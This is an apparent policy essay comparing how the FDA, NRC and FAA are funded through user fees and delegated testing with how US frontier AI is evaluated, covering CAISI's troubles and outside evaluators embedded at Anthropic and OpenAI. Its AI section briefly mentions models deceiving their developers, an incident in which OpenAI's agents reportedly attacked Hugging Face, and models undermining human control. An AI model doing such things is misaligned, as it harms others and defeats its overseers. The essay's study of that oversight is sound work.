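CAISI has had no permanent director since July 2026. The government hired one director in April and fired him within days, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The next, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has since also served as the center's acting director.

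The center also stopped publishing its reports on AI models, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The White House completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models that month but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. In November the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former officials, wrote that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

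Critics fear that political officials could change or suppress the center's findings to please the AI industry. The arrangement brings the examiners closer to a promoter, because the White House wants American AI to spread and launched the Genesis Mission, which the Energy Department carries out. An acting director who already runs NIST may have little time or authority to resist political pressure. Without published reports, outsiders cannot check whether the center has softened its conclusions.

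Others argue that working near the president could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. This is plausible because the White House budget office decides how much to request for the center. A warning about a dangerous model might also reach senior officials faster, and they could press the developer to delay the model's release even if the public never saw the test results.

The center could gain influence within the government while its findings became less credible to everyone else. The reported timing suggests that the White House arrangement did not by itself cause the halt in publication, since Congress was asking about the missing reports in August and the new reporting line was still described as recent in November. Moving the staff back to NIST might therefore not restart publication. Congress could require the center to publish its reports, as it did with the AEC's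 safety advisers in 1957, but exempt details that would help someone misuse a model.

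## Charging companies for their own examination

An examiner that is separate from any promoting agency still depends on the legislature for money. User fees reduce that dependence, because companies pay for much of the work and appropriators don't have to take the money from another program in the same bill. But an agency that depends on an industry's payments may be lenient with it. The evidence for such leniency is strongest where companies can choose their examiner, which drug and reactor makers in the United States cannot do.

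An agency that charges fees still depends partly on Congress. Every five years, lawmakers must renew the FDA's power to charge drug companies, and each year's appropriations must allow the agency to collect and spend the money. The agency still holds $78.9 million in fees from before 2010 that it cannot spend because no appropriation covers them, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025).

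### How the American drug fee works

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 charges companies in two ways. A company pays an application fee when it asks the FDA to approve a drug, then a yearly program fee for each approved product. Different strengths of one drug count as separate products, up to five per approval. The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* lists the current amounts:

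| Fee | FY2026 | FY2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Application with clinical data | $4,682,003 | $4,600,753 |
| Application without clinical data | $2,341,002 | $2,300,376 |
| Yearly program fee per product | $442,213 | $416,857 |

Drugs for rare diseases are usually exempt from the application fee, and a small company can ask the FDA to waive the fee for its first application. The FDA doesn't refund the fee if it rejects the drug.

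The FDA works backwards from a revenue target. It starts with a base amount in the law and adjusts it each year. For FY2026 the FDA calculated:

| Step | Amount ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Base amount | 1,434.4 |
| Inflation, 5.03% | 72.2 |
| Hiring and retention | 4.0 |
| Workload adjustment | 0 |
| Additional posts | 4.9 |
| Change to the reserve | 0 |
| Additional direct costs | 40.6 |
| Revenue target, rounded | 1,556.0 |

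The law then splits the target between the two fees:

- Application fee = 20% of the target ÷ expected applications = $311.2 million ÷ 66.469 = $4.68 million
- Program fee = 80% of the target ÷ expected products = $1,244.8 million ÷ 2,815 = $442,213

The number of applications is a ten-year average that counts an application without clinical data as half. Because the FDA sets fees to meet a revenue target, approving one more drug brings it no extra money once it recalculates them. The larger number of products lowers the fee on each.

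The workload adjustment is meant to match the FDA's staffing to the amount of work the industry brings it. The FDA forecasts how many applications, meetings and trials it will handle, then estimates how many staff it will need. Managers check whether the agency could put more money to use that year, and the FDA calculates the cost of any remaining need. For FY2026, its drug center expected 127 new applications, up from 115 in FY2024, but fewer meetings with companies. The FDA decided that the fees it already expected could pay for any additional staff, so it set the adjustment at zero.

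Most increases carry over into later years. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported an FY2027 base of $1,515.4 million, equal to the FY2026 total before the additional direct costs. An agency can therefore hire permanent reviewers when work increases, instead of relying on a one-year supplement.

In return for the fees, the FDA accepts deadlines. Its current agreement with industry commits it to decide on 90 percent of standard applications for new drugs within 10 months of the filing date, which falls 60 days after submission. For priority drugs the limit is six months. Either an approval or a rejection meets the deadline. The FDA reported that it met 8 of its 10 review goals in FY2025.

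### The floor under taxpayers' money

A legislature could respond to fees by cutting its own contribution. To prevent this, the law allows the FDA to collect fees only if Congress keeps the agency's ordinary appropriations at or above their FY1997 level, adjusted for consumer prices. The American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, calls this condition the appropriations "trigger". A related rule requires the agency to keep spending a minimum amount of taxpayers' money on drug review itself.

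Appropriators have a strong reason to keep funding above the floor. If the floor were $2 billion and Congress provided $1.9 billion, it would save $100 million but put more than $1.5 billion in drug fees at risk.

They have much less reason to go far above the floor, because it rises with prices and not with the number or complexity of drugs. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) stresses that, by law, fees cannot replace appropriations. Fees have still supplied all the growth in the human drugs program since FY2021, so the floor has not preserved the public's share of funding, though it does guard against a collapse in public funding.

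### The five-year negotiation

Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates deadlines, staffing and fees with the drug industry. It then sends Congress the resulting "commitment letter" with proposed changes to the law. Trade groups including PhRMA and the Biotechnology Innovation Organization represented the companies in the latest round (Al-Faruque, 2026, *PDUFA VIII*). Patient and consumer groups attended separate meetings. At one in April 2026, FDA officials outlined the proposed agreement to consumer groups, and participants raised concerns about public health and transparency, according to the minutes (FDA, 2026).

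Companies can use these talks to influence details of the FDA's finances. Current law requires the agency to hold a reserve of 10 to 14 weeks' operating money. The industry proposed 9 to 11 weeks, and the FDA would go no lower than 10 to 12. Al-Faruque reported that the agency worried low fee income could coincide with a government shutdown.

The FDA published the proposed letter for FY2028 through FY2032 in August 2026 and must send its final recommendations to Congress by January 15, 2027. Its present authority to charge drug companies ends on September 30, 2027. Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists several changes:

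- The base amount would fall by $48.3 million, mainly because of administrative savings.
- The FDA could use the workload adjustment less freely.
- The agency would set aside money to restore drug review staff to their FY2025 level.
- A company would pay half the application fee if its evidence included an early-stage trial based in the United States that began after October 1, 2027.

The last change would promote American research by discounting the examination fee for some companies. If the revenue target stayed the same, other companies would have to make up the difference.

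Congress seems likely to renew the fees, but could do so late. In November 2026 an FDA official said that the midterm elections would probably not affect renewal, according to RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*. In 2022 Congress renewed the fees on the day they were due to expire, after a dispute over unrelated amendments. RAPS reported that the FDA had estimated its drug fee reserve would last about five weeks. The reserve helped the agency avoid sending layoff notices, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers strike deal on ‘practically clean’ FDA user fee bill* (2022). The fees had reduced the FDA's risk from yearly appropriations but added a larger risk every five years, when they come up for renewal.

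### Hourly bills for reactors and shared fees in Europe

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must recover almost all of its budget from companies, except for activities that Congress or the commission has excluded. In *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), the NRC planned to collect $818.8 million of a $971.5 million budget. Bills for specific work, such as reviewing a design, would bring in $188.2 million. Annual fees on license holders would supply the other $630.6 million, including $5.55 million from each of 95 operating reactors.

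The hourly rate includes overhead:

- Standard rate = $788.9 million ÷ 2,343,090 staff hours = $337
- Rate for advanced reactors = $282.8 million ÷ 1,831,405 staff hours = $154

A 2024 law created the lower rate, which took effect in October 2025. The rate covers only the pay of staff working directly on reactor safety. A 20,000-hour review would cost an advanced-reactor company $3.1 million instead of $6.7 million. Taxpayers cover the overhead that the lower rate excludes, an estimated $19.4 million in FY2026. This is in effect a subsidy for new reactors, although it appears in the examiner's budget.

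The NRC's standard hourly rate rose by $19 in FY2026, mainly because the agency had about 121 fewer full-time-equivalent staff working directly on its programs. Its overhead barely changed, so each remaining hour of their work had to cover more of it. From August 2026, following a presidential order, the agency capped its total charge for many reviews. A cap makes costs predictable for applicants, but if a difficult review costs more than the cap, other license holders or taxpayers could end up paying the difference.

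The European Medicines Agency gets about 90% of its income from fees and pays part of that income to the national regulators whose experts assess the drugs. An EU regulation that took effect in 2025 tied the fees more closely to the cost of the work. The agency's scientific committee chooses the lead assessors for drugs that go through the agency. But under a separate European procedure, companies seeking approval in several countries choose which national regulator leads the review, so those regulators can compete for applications and the fees that come with them.

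### What happens when applications fall

Suppose an agency receives 60 applications a year. Each takes 5,000 hours to review, and an hour costs $200 including overhead.

- Fee = 5,000 × $200 = $1 million
- Yearly income = 60 × $1 million = $60 million

Then applications fall by a third, to 40. The effect depends on how the agency collects its money. The last two rows of the table use the same mix of charges as the FDA and the NRC.

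| Source of the $60 million | Income after the fall | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Application fees, price unchanged | $40 million | Agency loses a third of its income |
| Application fees, price reset | $60 million | Each applicant pays $1.5 million |
| 20% application fees, 80% yearly product fees | $56 million | Agency loses 7% of its income |
| 23% hourly bills, annual fees for the rest | $60 million | Annual fees rise by 10% |

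When applications fall by a third, the agency loses a third of its budget, or $20 million. If half of its costs are fixed, such as buildings, computers and inspections, the whole cut has to come from the other half. The agency would then have $10 million for reviewers instead of $30 million, a cut of two thirds, with only a third fewer applications to review. Replacing experienced reviewers when applications recovered could take years.

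Resetting the price avoids that problem but may discourage small companies from applying, which would push the price up again. The FDA's program fees and the NRC's annual fees reduce that risk because most of the money comes from products already in use.

The number of fee-paying applications to the FDA, counted in full-fee equivalents, fell from about 79 in FY2021 to 45 in FY2022. It recovered only to about 53 in FY2024, well below the average of 66 that the agency used to set the FY2026 fee. If the agency received 53 again in FY2026, application fees would raise $61 million less than planned, a shortfall equal to 4 percent of the revenue target. The FDA expected to begin that year with a reserve of about $300 million, so it could absorb the loss.

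Owners of existing reactors pay the NRC a higher annual fee when companies propose fewer new ones, because the agency has less work to bill by the hour. In FY2026, the NRC expected to bill reactor companies $158.6 million for hourly work, down from $174.1 million, partly because it had sped up license renewals and finished reviewing a small reactor design. That drop and a larger budget both contributed to a 4 percent rise in the annual fee per reactor.

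### Whether fees buy leniency

Critics of the fees that drug companies pay the FDA say the fees make the agency serve those companies. Deputy FDA Commissioner Grace Graham called for reform to ensure public trust, while Democratic Representative Jake Auchincloss defended the fees as effective, according to Citeline's *Debate On FDA User Fee Reauthorization Begins To Take Shape*.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives some of the best evidence that letting companies pay their examiners can corrupt the examination. Factories there normally hired and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly placed some factories in a system that assigned them an auditor, paid the auditor a fixed sum from a central fund and rechecked some of the readings. Under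 the usual system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. Under the new one, they reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of who paid.

Credit ratings offer a historical comparison. Moody's began charging the companies whose bonds it rated in 1970, while Standard & Poor's continued to charge investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that Moody's ratings were higher on average than Standard & Poor's in those years. Once Standard & Poor's also began charging companies, its ratings rose to match. A company paying for its rating could hire a different agency if it disliked the result.

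Fees can influence public regulators too. In *Funding and Incentives of Regulators*, a 2014 working paper, Roni Kisin and Asaf Manela found signs that American bank supervisors were more lenient toward banks that paid them more. Fees depended on a bank's size, and the rate changed at certain thresholds, so the researchers compared banks around those thresholds. An American bank can change supervisors by changing the type of license it holds, and the supervisor it leaves loses the bank's fees.

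A drug company cannot take its application to another American regulator, and the FDA collects the application fee whether or not it approves the drug. According to its preliminary figures, the FDA approved 76 percent of the priority applications filed in FY2024, and 68 percent of the standard ones, in the first round of review. Payment therefore doesn't guarantee prompt approval, though these rates don't prove that the FDA's decisions were right.

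The most direct test of how the FDA's funding affects review times is *Approval Times for New Drugs: Does the Source of Funding for FDA Staff Matter?* (2003), in which Daniel Carpenter and colleagues compared review times with the number of staff and the source of their funding. Reviews were faster when the agency had more staff, and it made little difference whether companies or taxpayers paid those staff. This supports the argument that an agency's size matters more to review speed than its source of income does. The study did not test whether reviewers who depended on fees accepted weaker evidence.

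Industry influence is more likely to come through the negotiation held every five years than through individual payments. Companies help set the FDA's deadlines, and deadline pressure can affect the quality of a decision no matter who pays the reviewer. Congress could keep the fees but set the deadlines without negotiating with industry, although companies might then resist renewing the fees.

### Fees for testing AI

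The US government can attach a fee to a drug application, but AI has no equivalent application. Developers can release a model without federal approval, and the Commerce Department's testing center examines models under voluntary agreements. Charging for those tests would give companies a reason to refuse them, so the government could depend on a fee only if the law required companies to pay it.

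Congress could add a testing fee to the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. The bill would require developers of advanced AI to take part in an Energy Department testing program before deployment, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. The fines would be a poor substitute for a fee, because a program that depended on them would run out of money if every company obeyed the law.

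The cost would be small for the largest developers. If six companies divided the center's requested FY2027 budget of $27 million equally, each would pay $4.5 million, slightly less than the fee for one drug application. But if one company left, the center would lose a sixth of its income until it reset the charge. Each company would also have more influence over the center than any one drug company has over the FDA. A legislature could reduce this danger by fixing the center's total budget in advance and dividing it again whenever the number of payers changed.

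Governments could divide the cost in several ways:

| Basis for the fee | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Each model tested | Follows the examiners' workload | Companies may call a new model a minor update |
| Computing power used in training | California, New York and EU laws already use thresholds | A cheaply trained model can still be dangerous |
| Company revenue | Follows ability to pay | Developers of free, downloadable models may pay little |
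| Number of users | Reflects how many people a fault could affect | Misses dangers that a few users can cause |

Computing power is a better basis for deciding which companies pay than for setting how much they pay. If the fee were proportional to it, a company would pay ten times as much for a model that used ten times the computing power, though testing might take little longer. An equal yearly charge on every large developer above the computing threshold would be simpler and would also fund work between releases. California's 2025 law on frontier AI defines large developers as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and using that definition would exempt small companies.

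#### The EU's fee on large platforms

The EU already charges a small group of technology companies for their own supervision. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission supervises online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission estimates its costs for the year and divides them among the companies, mainly by number of users. No company pays more than 0.05 percent of its worldwide profit. The first fees, for 2023, totaled about €45 million.

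Under the profit limit, a company that makes no profit pays nothing, however many users it has. Meta objected that this made profitable companies pay an unfair share. The same rule would work badly for AI, because a developer can spend so much on computing that it reports a loss in the year it releases its most capable model.

Meta and TikTok sued over the Commission's method of counting users. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set their 2023 fees. It ruled that the Commission should have put the method in a delegated act, a type of EU legislation that the Parliament and member governments can block, instead of in decisions addressed to each company. The court did not reject the fee itself, and it kept the annulled decisions in force for up to a year to give the Commission time to fix the problem. A law on AI fees could avoid a similar dispute by stating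 exactly how to measure computing power or revenue.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, imposes no similar yearly charge on developers of general-purpose models. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments that would have it organize tests of certain high-risk AI systems before sale and charge the companies for them. The charge would resemble a drug application fee, but it would apply to products such as AI for medical devices or hiring only if the Commission itself supervised them and they needed an outside assessment. It would not fund general testing of frontier models.

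New York may be better prepared to bill AI developers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI, in December 2025. It came with an agreement to create an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which already covers its costs by charging the banks and insurers it supervises. The department therefore has experience dividing its budget among companies of very different sizes.

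## Letting developers do part of the testing

User fees make companies pay for examination by public staff. Under *delegation*, the developer or a private body runs tests or makes findings on the regulator's behalf. A regulator with a small budget can then rely on much larger private spending, as long as it can still tell good work from bad, which the FAA could not do in the case of the Boeing 737 MAX.

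### Who tests and who judges

| | Medicines | Aircraft | Frontier AI in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs most tests | Drug company | Manufacturer | Developer |
| Judges the results | FDA staff | FAA staff, or company staff the FAA has authorized | Developer |
| Evidence the government sees | Full trial data | What the FAA requests or the company reports | Mostly what the developer chooses to share |
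| Federal approval before release | Required | Required | Not required |

A drug company must follow the FDA's rules when it runs clinical trials. It submits a plan before giving a new drug to people, and the FDA has 30 days to stop the trial. For the large trials that decide approval, the company and the FDA usually agree in advance on how many patients to enroll and what will count as success, so the company cannot choose the most favorable measure afterwards. The company later submits records for individual patients so that FDA statisticians can rerun the analysis. Inspectors also visit some of the hospitals and compare the data with patients' files.

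The FAA also delegates some of the judging. A new airliner has to meet a very large number of safety requirements, and an engineer employed by the manufacturer can sign the official finding that a part meets one of them. The largest manufacturers have units of such staff under an arrangement called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). The FAA decides which findings to make itself and which to leave to each unit.

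AI developers in the United States choose their own tests and decide what the results mean. California's 2025 law on frontier AI makes large developers publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved, but it doesn't require them to use outside evaluators.

### Why regulators delegate

The people who know most about a new aircraft are usually its designers, and the government would struggle to match their salaries. Company staff can also check a part as soon as it is ready, which lets the FAA's engineers concentrate on whatever is new or dangerous.

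Delegation saves the public a lot of money. Accounts of the 737 MAX commonly put Boeing's unit at about 1,500 people. The FAA's safety organization costs about $240,000 per employee, so replacing all 1,500 with federal staff would cost about $360 million a year, nearly as much as the entire Aircraft Certification Service received in FY2026. The $360 million is an upper estimate for one company, because some of Boeing's authorized staff also do ordinary engineering work.

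Supporters also point to the safety record. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no large American airline had a passenger flight crash that killed more than one person, and the FAA relied on company staff throughout. But pilots, airlines and air traffic controllers deserve much of the credit, and the record doesn't include the two 737 MAX crashes because they happened abroad.

After the crashes, Good Morning America reported that critics say delegation creates a conflict of interest. Stephen Dickson, then head of the FAA, told a House committee that the certification system was not broken but could be better.

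### What the FAA did not know about the 737 MAX

The FAA approved the first 737 MAX on March 8, 2017 by amending the certificate for older 737s. It was the twelfth variant of the 737, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). When the FAA amends a certificate, it mainly examines what has changed, so its review depends heavily on how the manufacturer describes the changes.

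One change was flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, tended to push the nose up in some steep maneuvers. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal tail to push the nose down, without any command from the pilots. It took the aircraft's angle from only one of the two sensors on board. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly. In 2016 Boeing extended the software to lower speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6.

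Boeing had a strong commercial reason to present MCAS as a minor addition. Airlines wanted pilots of older 737s to switch to the MAX without expensive simulator sessions. Boeing announced in July 2014 that pilots could do this, two years before the FAA decided the question, according to the House committee's *Final Committee Report*. In March 2017, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 wrote of a simulator requirement that "Boeing will not allow that to happen". In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that set the training requirements.

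The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, as auditors found in the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a 2021 report. That crash, of a Lion Air flight in October 2018, killed 189 people. In December 2018 Boeing told the FAA several things about its work before certification, which the House committee lists:

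- Boeing had not used a simulator to test how pilots would cope with a combination of failures that set off MCAS by mistake.
- It had not redone its failure assessments after changing the software in 2016.
- It had not analyzed what would happen if one angle sensor failed and the other then gave false readings, because it considered this extremely improbable. It had also judged that a slow reaction by the pilots in that situation could be catastrophic.

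Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a fault within about four seconds. One of its test pilots took ten seconds in a Boeing simulator test and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing also waited 14 months to tell the FAA that a light meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on more than 80 percent of the fleet.

The FAA office that oversaw Boeing's delegated unit had 47 employees, according to World of Aviation's account of the audit. The unit had about 1,500 people, or roughly 32 for each FAA employee. Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) reported that the FAA was still short of engineering resources two years after the crashes.

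The shortage of overseers is only part of the explanation, because more staff checking against the same rules might have approved the same software. The FAA did not find that any of Boeing's omissions broke its regulations, and the inspector general's auditors concluded that both Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process.

The FAA also made a serious mistake by letting the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the MCAS software. In December 2018 it had estimated that, without a fix, MCAS could cause 15 more fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during the life of the fleet. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed, killing 157 people. The House committee's majority staff blamed Boeing's engineering and secrecy as well as "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", according to the committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release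 Final Committee Report* (2020).

The FAA's own tests were not always independent of Boeing either. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing improperly influenced simulator tests of pilots' reaction times while the FAA was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again.

### Delegation since the crashes

In September 2020 the House committee considered a reform bill based on its staff's findings, according to its *Opening Statements from Chairs DeFazio and Larsen During Full T&I Committee Markup* (2020). That December Congress enacted the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but changed its terms:

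- The FAA must approve each member of a large manufacturer's delegated unit.
- It may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the company's assumptions about how pilots will behave.
- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command.
- Managers who interfere with delegated staff face fines.

The second and third rules closely match what went wrong with MCAS. They will help less with the next unfamiliar hazard if nobody at the FAA knows which assumption to question. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General made 14 recommendations, and the FAA accepted all of them. But in 2021 the office doubted that the FAA's oversight could reliably spot future high-risk problems in Boeing's unit.

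The law also set up a group of experts, which reported in 2024. It found that Boeing had made it harder for managers to pressure delegated staff, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough decisions. A month before the report, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted its bolts. This production fault was unrelated to the findings on MCAS, but it led the FAA to put more inspectors in Boeing's factories.

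Boeing still has its delegated unit, whose authorization the FAA renewed for three years from June 2025. From 2019 the FAA issued the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX itself, but in September 2025 it let Boeing issue them again in alternate weeks. The FAA said this would free its inspectors to watch production more closely. This is a reasonable use of delegation if the inspectors do move to the factory floor, since defects are easier to see there than in a finished aircraft.

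### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, promised "employee-like access" for outside evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon pledged something similar. Both companies had previously let outsiders test some models, often just before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, argues that testing just before release is too late. A model can cause harm while only the company's own staff are using it, and the risk also depends on how the company monitors it. Apollo says that testing a finished model could not have caught an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

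Anthropic began with METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their models. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo and two other organizations in November. Transluce studies how models behave, and Goodfire studies how they work internally.

| Evaluator and company | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with company laptops, offices and internal tools | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions |
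| Apollo at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | Versions of a model and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts | Redactions, and no results on models used only inside OpenAI |
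| Goodfire at OpenAI | Internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

METR's access at Anthropic is the broadest. Its staff have roughly the same tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, and the company encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues, according to Dmytro Syzov's report for the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026). Anthropic can require redactions in set categories, such as customer data and model designs, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

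OpenAI's terms are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. An unredacted report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomed the program but wrote that it did not meet Altman's pledge.

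Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, raised a more practical objection in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages, and only two of the groups seem free to talk to employees, who can point out what an outsider has missed. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time.

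Payment is less of a concern with METR and Transluce than it would be with an ordinary auditor. METR is funded by donations and accepts no money from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment and desks. Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. Mowshowitz compared its role to contract work and cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.

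#### What METR's reviews of Anthropic have shown

METR has been willing to criticize Anthropic. In a May 2026 review, it found that one of the company's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion about AI automating research. In November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

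Outsiders can check very little of the evidence for that November judgment. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because, it said, the material could help other developers move faster. An October review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, had no redactions, although Anthropic could have vetoed it. But the reviewers had worked only from the company's internal report. METR had deeper access, so its judgment was better informed, but readers have to take more of it on trust.

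In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, the organization is small, and it has no authority that Anthropic cannot withdraw. The last reason is the strongest. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks, but a bank cannot send its examiners away, and their agency can restrict the bank's business.

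Boeing pays the delegated staff who sign its findings, but the FAA can overrule them and ground the aircraft. METR's embedded staff have the opposite weakness, since no public body has to approve the model, though Anthropic does not pay METR.

### Proposals to license private evaluators

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have argued for "regulatory markets", which would give private evaluators a legal role. The government would set outcomes, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private bodies to work out how to achieve them. Developers would have to buy the services of one of these bodies, and the government would withdraw the license of any body that failed to deliver the outcomes.

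A 2025 California bill, SB 813, proposed voluntary certification of AI models. As introduced, it would have let the state's attorney general approve private organizations to certify models and would have given developers of certified models some protection against lawsuits. The legislature did not pass it that year.

Supporters expect licensed evaluators to pay better salaries than a government and to adapt faster. But developers may choose the most lenient evaluator. Europe has had this problem with medical devices, which private "notified bodies" certify for a fee paid by the manufacturer. One of these bodies, TÜV Rheinland, had certified the quality system of the French company PIP, which for years filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. The fraud came to light in 2010 after French government inspectors visited the factory.

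A public body could instead assign and pay the evaluators and recheck their work, as happened with pollution auditors in the Gujarat experiment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) proposes a weaker safeguard, under which evaluators hold no shares in the company and do not depend on it financially.

Licensing also requires a standard. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own views, wrote that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. An evaluator can already check whether a company followed its own safety policy, but a certificate that a model is safe would rest largely on the evaluator's opinion. A license might make that opinion look more certain than it is.

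### What delegation does to the ratio

Handing testing to developers raises the promotion-to-evaluation ratio even when total spending on testing increases. Suppose a government spends $1,000 million promoting a technology and $100 million testing it, a ratio of 10:1. It then hands most of the testing to developers, who spend $150 million, and keeps $20 million for checking their work. Total spending on testing rises to $170 million, but the ratio rises to 50:1 because it counts only government spending.

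In aviation, the effect is large enough to change the comparison with other sectors. Boeing's unit might cost $360 million if its staff were federal employees. Adding that amount to spending on aircraft certification would lower the ratio of NASA's aeronautics budget to certification spending from 2.5:1 to about 1.3:1. The ratio of NASA's aeronautics budget to spending on the whole safety organization would fall less, from 0.52:1 to 0.43:1.

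The $20 million in the example is enough only if it buys real checks. An overseer who rechecks a random share *p* of findings, when *k* of them are wrong, has this chance of catching at least one:

- Chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If the overseer rechecks a random 3 percent of findings, it has a 46 percent chance of catching at least one of 20 bad findings by a company, but only a 3 percent chance of catching a single bad one. Random checks are therefore a good way to expose a careless company, but they would probably miss one dangerous mistake like MCAS. To find such a mistake, an agency needs engineers who understand the design well enough to pick out the riskiest findings and examine those themselves.

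Penalties also have to be high when detection is unlikely. If hiding a bad result saves a company $10 million and the chance of discovery is 3 percent, the fine has to exceed $333 million before hiding the result costs more than it saves, on average. The agency must be able to get the original data, because a company will leave out of its summary whatever it overlooked or wanted to hide.

The FDA can do most of this because it has the patient records, its own statisticians and the power to refuse a drug. Its comparatively small budget is therefore easier to defend than if it saw only summaries. CAISI has specialists who can run their own tests, but it has no right to see the developers' tests and cannot stop a release. This makes a budget of $10 million or even $27 million hard to justify on the grounds that developers do the rest of the testing.

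Governments can also pay private evaluators. METR has received funding from UK AISI and has a contract to advise the EU AI Office on the risk of losing control of AI. This money counts as public evaluation spending, and it buys expertise without making the evaluator dependent on the companies it examines. But it does not give METR a right to access those companies' systems, which still requires the developer's permission or a law.

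## Why the ratios differ between sectors

Delegation reduces what a government spends on examiners, but it cannot explain most of the differences between sectors. Aircraft makers do much of the FAA's checking, yet the FAA still costs more than the research it oversees. Five other explanations are plausible:

- A law that requires approval before sale creates work that legislators have to fund.
- Disasters lead legislators to spend more on testing.
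- Promotion benefits organized groups, while the benefits of testing are spread thinly over the public.
- Rivalry with other countries makes governments spend more on promotion.
- Governments pay for a larger share of invention in some fields than in others.

Medicines and AI both have higher ratios of promotion to evaluation spending than nuclear energy, medicines because research is so well funded and AI because testing is so poorly funded. NIH has 27 times the budget of the Office of Nuclear Energy, while the FDA's drug and biologics programs have only three times the budget of the NRC. The $1.2 billion requested for promoting AI is about two thirds of the nuclear office's budget, but the $27 million requested for the testing center is one thirty-sixth of the NRC's.

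### Approval before sale

If approval duties bring in money, testing should be well funded for medicines, reactors and aircraft, which need approval, and poorly funded for AI models, which don't. This prediction is correct for all four, but approval duties don't explain why the ratio for medicines is about 30 times the ratio for aviation.

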